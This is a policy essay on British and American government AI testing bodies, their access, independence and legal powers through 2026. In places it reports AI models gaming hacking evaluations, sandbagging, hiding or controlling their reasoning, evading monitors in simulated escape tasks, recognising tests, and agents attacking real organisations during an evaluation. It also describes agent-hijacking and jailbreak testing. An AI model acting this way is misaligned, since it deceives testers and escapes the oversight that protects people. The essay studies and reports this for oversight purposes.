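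Early in 2026 the institute ran seven models on two such ranges. In April it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. It reported continued improvement on the capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of those simulations. The institute also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can carry out on their own. That length had been doubling every few months, and the doubling was speeding up. The newest models were ahead of even the faster trend.

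Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that "many other countries" were extremely interested in learning from the institute after the Mythos tests, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners. The same month, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that AI models were becoming capable of work that had required rare expertise. Anthropic had already announced much the same about its own model, so it is hard to say how much the institute's tests added to the ministers' alarm, but they did give ministers a source other than the company selling the model.

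The institute has also been frank about the weaknesses of its measurements. It found that raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent may use during a test changes how capable the model appears and how fast the whole field seems to be moving. A score therefore means little unless that limit is known, much as a seismic magnitude meant little without knowledge of the rock. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in every one of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds a way round the task may get credit for an ability it lacks. A model can also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which is called sandbagging. In late 2025 the institute published a contest between testers and models designed to hide what they could do, comparing ten detection methods.

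The institute also compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on hacking tasks. It found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If this holds, an agreement that restrained only the companies at the frontier would delay public access to the same abilities by less than a year. Narayan made a similar argument in October, saying that openly distributed models made it impossible for Britain to act as "an isolated island".

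The institute published its most worrying result in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and human or automated supervisors read it for signs of trouble. The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures while a monitor watched. When the monitor could see only their actions, recent models evaded it more often than older ones did. The institute concluded that no other method of supervision can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

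In 96% of cases in one alignment test in the report, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated. This is awkward for the institute, because if a model suspects a test and behaves well, the testers learn little about how it would behave when nobody is checking. Inspectors have always faced this problem with people, but not with warheads, which don't behave differently when measured.

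As with decoupling, the inspectors themselves have found that inspection may not work. Teller wanted such a result, but the institute's interests are more mixed. A finding that models can detect its tests makes its reassurances less valuable, but also strengthens its case for more funding. The evidence is best judged on its details, and the institute at least published its findings.

### The accident in its own tests

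During what it called a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, the institute discovered that AI agents meant to attack only simulated targets had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It published an incident report by late September. A second study, published on October 23, examined why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.

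The accident reflects poorly on the institute's precautions, particularly because its own research had already shown the risk. In March it published a set of tests that measure whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In April it described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Staff therefore had reason to assume that a much stronger model would find any remaining gap. The word "sustained" also suggests that nobody stopped the agents quickly.

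The institute behaved better afterwards. It disclosed the incident plainly and under its own name while the government was boasting of its expertise. On September 28 it reported simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same general kind of attack more often than earlier OpenAI models had, so the fault was not unique to Anthropic. Rather than simply blaming the model, on October 1 the institute described the changes it had made to its own security and acknowledged that work remained.

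Still, the institute was investigating itself. When an airliner crashes, someone other than the airline writes the official report, and an accident that reached real people probably deserved an outside investigation too. Independence would matter much more under an international agreement. A foreign government asked to hand over its best model for testing would want to know that the testers could contain it, and a candid account of a failure would only partly reassure that government.

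### Evaluators inside the companies

By the autumn of 2026 some private groups had closer access than the institute appears to have. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six employees of METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

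OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

By then METR had taken a closer look at Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess, published on October 20, was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

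The distinction matters because safety that depends on a model being weak does not carry over to a stronger model, and companies were releasing stronger models every few months. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The six METR staff resemble Garwin and Bethe in 1978, who knew the secrets but had careers elsewhere. Carter heard from them too late, but evaluators who already work on site could give a government a second opinion before it settles on a policy.

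But unlike the British institute, a private body such as METR reports to no minister and has no duty to any electorate. It also cannot count on intelligence from its own or allied governments. Such intelligence allowed Britain's cyber agency to confirm in December 2026, after an American briefing, that newly discovered weaknesses in cryptography were real. A foreign ministry would also struggle to put METR on a delegation to represent a state. The comparison with bank examiners is slightly too generous, because a bank cannot make its examiners leave. Anthropic invited METR in, and nothing in the announcement gives a government the right to keep it there.

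Such deep access also weakens one excuse for restricting the British institute's access. If Anthropic can let six outsiders work almost as employees without losing its secrets, it could presumably admit six British officials with security clearances. The obstacle in September was the White House, and METR, being American, did not face it in the same way.

### The letter to the prime minister

The institute's standing in government became clearer over three days in November. On Saturday the 28th, Burnham called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their research. The directors' letter is dated the next day. On Monday he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons committees, and had the letter published that afternoon. The government's record lists the letter as AI Security Institute (2026),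 with the prime minister's office as publisher.

According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. Drawing on his talks with the institute and the companies, Burnham told the committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He spoke days after a cyber-attack on the work and pensions ministry that he believed AI had assisted.

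He then acted on the advice. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He wants countries to agree on four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
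- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries.

This is impressive influence for a three-year-old institute. Agnew and Batzel needed Schlesinger to get them a meeting with Carter, whereas De Zoete and Burnikell warned the head of government directly, and the public could read their warning a day later.

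The Geneva experts of 1958 had no instructions on how much risk to accept. The task Burnham gave the institute has the same gap, because "independent experts can check" does not specify an acceptable level of risk. Somebody has to decide how likely a disaster may be before a company must stop, and that is a political decision. If ministers do not make it, the institute's engineers will make it for them in a technical annex.

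The letter is also weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because Burnham was preparing to make AI safety the centrepiece of his G20 presidency and a warning from his own experts helped him do it. A harder test would be telling him that a model his government was counting on for economic growth was too dangerous to use. American law protects weapons laboratory directors who write such warnings about the nuclear stockpile and requires the president to forward their letters to Congress. The British directors are ministry officials, and their letter became public because the prime minister chose to release it.

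The institute has been less responsive to Parliament. In September 2026 Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date the institute then offered fell in a recess, when members would be away. The institute may simply have been overworked during a difficult summer. But a treaty has to outlast the government that signs it, so the institute's advice also needs to convince the opposition, which will be hard if only ministers can question it.

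### The argument over legal powers

At the 2024 election the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later its government had not delivered it, and the events of September made this harder to defend. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by oliritchie, argues that the promise was based on guesses about what AI might one day do, and that Mythos had since removed the guesswork by uncovering thousands of unknown security flaws. In the Commons an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through the institute were still enough. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that existing regulations cover AI at the point of use, and that a law passed in 2026 gave the government powers over chatbots.

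Under regulation at the point of use, a banking regulator deals with AI in banking and a medical regulator with AI in hospitals. This works tolerably for a biased loan decision but does little about a model that can break into computers. The harm from such a model may come from someone no British regulator supervises, or from a test the developer runs before release.

Some politicians want to go much further. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a multinational treaty instead. Dacombe thinks that the fears behind the ban are legitimate but misdirected, and that Britain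 would do better to use its soft power.

Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that Parliament's early laws against child labour in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors in 1833. He took this to show that expertise matters as much as legislation, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The comparison supports his critics at least as much as it supports him, because the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while the institute still has to ask for access.

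There are some good reasons for caution about giving the institute the right to examine finished models and block their sale. Companies show a research partner things that their lawyers would never let a regulator see, so the institute might gain guaranteed access to finished models but lose access to the companies' internal monitors. It might also work more slowly, if Araujo and colleagues are right about the benefits of having no regulatory power. An institute that could block a sale would also have a reason to defend its past decisions. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the power to a separate regulator, with the institute as its adviser.

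The more serious difficulty is which models a law could cover. The obvious law would require a company to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. That would have covered GPT-6 Astra, which the institute tested anyway, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. A broader law could demand any frontier model from a company with British staff or customers. But Britain would then have been ordering Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1 while the American government asked it not to, and it is fairly clear that Anthropic would have complied with the American request.

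A statutory right to test would still be worth having, because it would stop companies from withdrawing at will and would bind Google DeepMind, which is based in London, more firmly than other companies. For American models, though, Britain also needs a durable agreement with Washington, and Narayan declined to call the arrangement he announced in October permanent.

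## The US institute from 2023 to 2026

In September 2026 the White House insisted that American officials see new AI models before the British did. The US institute was the obvious civilian body to examine them, but it had about a sixth of the British institute's funding and no permanent director. The administration had told it in June to stop publishing its reviews of AI models, and it was about to get its third name in three years.

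### Three names and no statute

President Biden's Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. The department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency responsible for weights, measures and technical standards. Its job was to test advanced models for dangers to national security and public safety, and to write voluntary guidelines for developers. Congress passed no law to create it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but did not close the institute.

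In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, dropping the word "safety". Again, the change was made by announcement rather than by statute. The institute became industry's main point of contact in government. It kept the job of testing models, but was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. Its new jobs included comparing American models with those of rival countries and looking for hidden back doors in foreign ones.

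A month later Trump's AI Action Plan gave the institute another task, studying how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points. The plan also called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guide to AI risk. By March 2026 the emphasis had moved a long way. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee that month list five areas of focus for the institute, including spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the "international environment" in favour of American AI, and tracking competition with China.

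In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports. As a result, CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are essentially those from 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI".

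Under one item on that list, the institute is to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This duty would matter a great deal in arms control. It might well give the institute's experts a seat in negotiations, but they would arrive with instructions to resist much of what the other delegations wanted. The Livermore scientists who went to Geneva in 1958 also had a stake in continued testing, but defending it was not part of their official duties.

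### Ten million dollars and a few dozen people

The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, puts the year's total at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology. On that figure, the British budget is almost six times as large. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The larger American figure is about a thousandth of what the three weapons laboratories spend, and a third of it is temporary.

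Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American one. The British institute has over 100 technical staff, so the American total is probably a few dozen. Many people in Washington think the American institute has some of the best technical talent in the government. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. The institute has also published original work, including research on how AI agents cheat in tests and guidance on the statistics of evaluations.

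The institute's trouble in 2026 was mostly turnover in its leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and left after three months. On July 21, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. Raman still held both jobs in November, and other staff had also left by then.

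It isn't clear whether Fall resigned or was forced out. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about the institute in August. Khanna (2026) says in one paragraph that Fall resigned, but in another he cites public reports that the White House had ousted both men.

Burns's removal is the more worrying of the two. He had been there only four days and can hardly have produced a finding that anyone objected to, so the objection seems to have been to his former employer. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and nearly everyone who knows how to build them has worked for one. If a quarrel between the president and a company rules out its former employees, the institute will have to choose from people who know less. Harold Agnew, by contrast, remained director of Los Alamos after spending two hours telling President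 Carter that his treaty was a mistake.

### What the companies supply

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. The agreements are memoranda of understanding, which set out what each side means to do. The slides from NIST describe what the institute gets under such memoranda:

- It can use models both before and after their release.
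- The company waives its terms of service, which would normally forbid anyone to attack the model's safeguards or probe it for security holes.
- The institute reports its results to the company in confidence, so that the company can improve its safeguards and the institute its methods.

The institute gets private benchmarks through separate research agreements with groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio. These are useful because the answers to a public test may be in a model's training data.

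A company could almost certainly stop cooperating with the institute. NIST calls the agreements voluntary, and Transformer notes that neither the companies nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to listen to the institute. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the newer agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

A company that walked away might still regret it, because the government has other powers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used a little-known authority to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. According to a letter from five Democrats (U.S. Senate, 2026), the government first cited a secret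 national security concern and later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The department restored access for some trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

Officials had to judge how dangerous one weakness in one model was and whether it justified shutting off a product used around the world, a decision for which a government needs a technical authority. The institute seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the institute's evaluations had little effect. The Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff then pressed the Commerce Department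 to reopen access.

Transformer wants a stronger institute, and much of its account rests on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting. It notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American one with none. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the American institute gives companies its results in confidence and may have found flaws that nobody mentioned. Still, the commerce secretary apparently made little use of the country's best civilian testers, who worked in his own department.

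### The evaluation of DeepSeek

The institute's best-known publication is an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, released on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

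One of the security tests measured agent hijacking. For example, a user might ask an AI agent to sort through some emails, including one from an attacker that tells the agent to send the user's password to a stranger. A secure agent would read the message without obeying it. To test this without hurting anyone, the institute had built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model followed the planted instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents running on the American frontier models.

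When testers used a common jailbreaking technique in another test, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

A fixed list of attacks can make a model look more secure than it is, because its makers may have trained it against those attacks. The institute has since built a system that searches for new ones. It tries a set of attacks, keeps those that come closest to working, varies them and tries again. Each model is scored by how much searching it takes to break it. According to the NIST slides, the system found strong attacks against leading models, and the Chinese models were much easier to break.

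Critics complain that this work serves American trade. The evaluation also compared prices, and one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. It counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. Lutnick used its publication to warn against relying on foreign AI. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, defends the institute in a way that rather supports the complaint. In a letter to the White House, Budd (2026) praises the institute's work on DeepSeek for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

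I would separate the measurements from the purpose, but a report of this kind makes that hard for a foreign reader.

Judging which model is dangerous doesn't require knowing which is cheaper. The security results are more credible because outsiders can check them. DeepSeek's weights are public, so a Chinese university that doubts the hijacking figures can run similar tests and publish a different answer. American seismologists had no such way to settle their argument in the 1980s over the yields of Soviet nuclear tests.

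### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The pause was to last while agencies carried out a June 2 executive order, which gave the National Security Agency and others a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities.

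Budd's letter followed on June 26. Budd, a Republican, backed the administration's security work and the National Security Agency's part in it, but asked that the institute be free to publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on its findings.

Democrats pressed harder in August, when the five senators asked which agencies and officials, including the institute, decide whether a model is too risky to release. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the testing, and argued that unpredictable, secret decisions would push customers towards Chinese models. Khanna complained that the institute's latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although Trump's Action Plan had asked for that coverage. He gave Lutnick until September 1 to justify the halt in publication, the removal of the two directors and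 the missing web page.

The institute still published some of its research after the *Journal*'s story, although the Associated Press later wrote that it had stopped. It published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the story. In July it and the British institute jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking. If the institute now publishes assessments only of Chinese models, the American public cannot learn what its government's testers think of American ones, and a foreign government would find the complaint about trade rivalry much easier to believe.

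The institute also continued to write guidance, and in October it published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.) The document lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might get out of control during training or testing. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that breach the limits or human oversight their operator has set. An international agreement on reporting accidents would need this sort of definition. The last two practices are to notify the government and to share information publicly.

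On November 24 the institute followed this with a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people can do something with a model's help than without it. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the public can comment until February 22. So the institute can still tell others how to measure danger, and seems restricted mainly in what it may say about particular models.

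### Closer to the White House

On October 12 the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had asked companies to withhold new models from the British. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

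On November 8 the Associated Press added that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who declined to be named because they feared reprisals against current staff.

Some critics worry that the White House could now soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think the institute might gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. The second view has some merit. The institute had tested the model in question in June and hardly anyone with power took notice, so its distance from the White House did it little good. President Eisenhower's science advisers also worked for the White House, and their panel under Hans Bethe gave him a more balanced view of a test ban than the Atomic Energy Commission did.

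But Bethe could return to his professorship at Cornell, and the institute's officials have no similar protection. The White House's record in 2026 is also discouraging. According to The Information, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute about six months before October, or around April. Budd addressed his June letter to those two men and copied Lutnick, so he evidently thought they were in charge. If the dates are right, the White House already shared control of the institute when it was ordered to stop publishing, and the institute had gained neither a larger regular budget nor much say over Mythos in return.

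Reporting findings "informally" is also a problem. The weapons laboratory directors' annual letters leave a written record, but if an official tells a White House aide about a finding in conversation, Congress cannot later compare what the testers found with what the president heard.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. The statement did not address who can change the institute's findings.

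### Bills to put the institute into law

Two proposals in Congress would have given the institute a legal footing in 2026. Transformer describes both:

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the institute | $20 million | $100 million |
| Location | Stays in NIST; a study would consider a move | Leaves NIST but stays in the Commerce Department |
| Role | Writes its present work into law | Also licenses and oversees private auditors of AI models |
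| Progress by July 2026 | The House Science Committee had worked through the text | Discussion draft, not yet introduced |

Some members wanted the smaller bill to come closer to $100 million, but the House Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million, and a procedural rule stopped the members from offering their amendments. The $20 million would be only a third more than the institute had that year, including its loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected that it would let the institute do what it was already doing "maybe a little bit better".

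The larger bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bring the US institute's budget to roughly the level of its British counterpart. It would require frontier companies to hire a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The bill ran into trouble because it would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept.

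Some members have considered moving the institute from the Commerce Department to the departments of Energy, War or State. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling a successful company that its product is dangerous. The institute's own mandate to promote American AI is an example of this conflict. A move to the Energy Department would bring the institute closer to the weapons laboratories, with which it already shares a task force.

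If a bill doesn't pass by early January 2027, when the present Congress ends, its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats won both houses in November, which should help. Khanna and the five senators will be in the majority, and Democratic-led committees will be able to use subpoenas to get the kind of answers that Khanna could only request. The new majority can also raise the spending ceiling and drop the clause on state laws. But that clause helped make the larger bill attractive to the industry and to many Republicans, and any bill still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

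A small statute therefore looks more likely than a large one. Members of both parties want the institute to do more, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. Congress could also increase the institute's budget without a new statute, through the annual spending bills, which presidents find harder to veto. Trump has less reason to accept a law that limits his control over the institute.

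Even if Congress funded the institute and established it in law, its advice would need further protection, because a president could still dismiss its director and a commerce secretary could still withhold its reports. The weapons laboratories were already about half a century old when Congress gave their directors' advice legal protection.

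## The National Security Agency's role in testing AI models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to judge how dangerous AI models' hacking abilities are, a week before reports that the administration had told the US institute to stop publishing. The NSA intercepts and decodes foreign communications and helps protect the American government's classified networks. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. In some ways the NSA resembles a weapons laboratory more than either AI institute does. It is a large and permanent part of the defence establishment, and its staff know things they could not have learned at a university. But it keeps nearly all of that knowledge secret, which makes its findings hard to use in a negotiation.

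### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack.
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
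3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Trump's executive order on AI rules out any compulsory licence. But in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, noted that a company that declines to hand over its model still "can't decline the label". The company may never see the test, and officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate".

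An earlier draft proposed 90 days of access. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign, saying he did not want to hinder the American lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying a release. The testers must therefore finish in whatever time a company would have spent preparing for launch anyway.

The order's testing covers only hacking. A model that was poor at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold even if it could help someone make a dangerous virus.

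The order does not mention the US institute. The institute's department is involved in the testing only because the lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. In May the institute had seemed the natural place for this work. It was already testing models before their release, as the James Madison Institute pointed out, and two commentators, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, had suggested that companies show the US institute any model with substantially new abilities a few weeks before launch, which would have needed no new law. Trump's order adopted a similar timetable but put other agencies in charge. The institute kept its own agreements with the companies, and its work on biological and chemical dangers still has no equivalent in the NSA's process.

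### The unpublished framework

Officials met their August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmark and the thresholds were classified. The framework as a whole was not classified, but the White House would not release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and White House staff went through the final version with technology companies on August 4.

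The White House had still not published the framework by October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question had practical importance in London because the White House had delayed the British institute's access in September. Outsiders could not tell whether the framework required the delay or an official had chosen to impose it.

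*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports one leaked detail, from three people familiar with the policy: the framework would not apply to open-weight models. These models are less capable than the best closed ones, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to submit one to the NSA. But based on the British institute's measurements, the exempt models will probably match the covered models' current hacking ability within a year.

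The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Most of the evidence for this comes from June, before the framework existed. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials applied export-control law to Anthropic's Fable 5 after a jailbreak report that apparently came from Amazon, and they had no agreed threshold for danger. Two weeks later, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took the two cases as proof that the order had really set up a licensing system.

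That gives the order too much credit, since neither case used its procedures. Courts would also quickly stop compulsory vetting that had no statute behind it, as Just Security argues. But a company that has seen the government cut off a competitor's product overnight has a strong reason to volunteer, so the NSA's access is probably more secure than the British institute's. That access could weaken if a court or a later president removed the threat.

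### Outside assessors

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. (Strictly, the order has the director set the threshold and leaves "the Federal Government" to apply it, but it names no other official to do so.) Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake.

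Mistakes are likely, because hacking tests are hard to get right. The British institute found that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, and that a model's apparent ability depends on how much computing power the testers allow it. It published both findings, so other testers could check their own tests for the same faults. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar fault, a model could have the wrong label for years without its developer learning why.

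Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these as contractor-run research institutions that depend on federal money. Each has a long-term relationship with the agency that supports it, an arrangement meant to help it recruit specialists and give objective advice. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are all FFRDCs.

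The article names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure buildings. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners, because the order contains none.

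Liu concedes that another layer of review would take time and money but considers the burden manageable. Time may be the bigger problem because the whole review lasts 30 days, although the centres could examine the benchmark itself between releases. A more basic weakness is that the centres would be independent of the AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which funds them and includes the NSA. The article presents their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and these would help the centres start quickly. But the panels that corrected the weapons laboratories were effective in large part because members such as Bethe and Garwin had careers elsewhere. The plan would work better if the assessors reported to Congress as well as to the Defense Department, which renews their contracts.

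The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* also suggests a new research centre for the Commerce Department. It would measure and evaluate models, develop the benchmarks behind international standards, and compete with industry for staff. It would take much longer to start than the four existing centres and would do less to check the NSA, but it would be more useful for arms control, because a civilian laboratory could publish its methods and send its scientists abroad to defend them.

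### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. A public benchmark soon loses its value, because models may train on the answers. Publishing a threshold shows an adversary what the NSA considers a serious attack, and perhaps which American systems could not withstand one. The best tests may also use the agency's own methods of breaking into foreign computers, which would stop working once the computers' owners knew about them. Companies will also reveal more about a model if they trust the government not to pass the information on to competitors.

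Some findings are dangerous in themselves. A detailed report on how a model broke into a power company's network would be a set of instructions for doing it again. (Collecting such reports carries its own risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that attackers may target federal systems that hold so much sensitive material about models.)

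These arguments apply to the test questions, scores and methods, but hardly to the rules, because knowing how long a company must wait for a decision doesn't help anyone break into a computer. The White House implicitly accepted this when it left the framework unclassified.

Secrecy can also distort public debate. This happened in 1959, while the government was hiding Latter's work on decoupling, and something similar happened in the first week of December 2026.

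### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published research on a possible attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The company had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government, and the cryptographers judged that it did not threaten any encryption in use.

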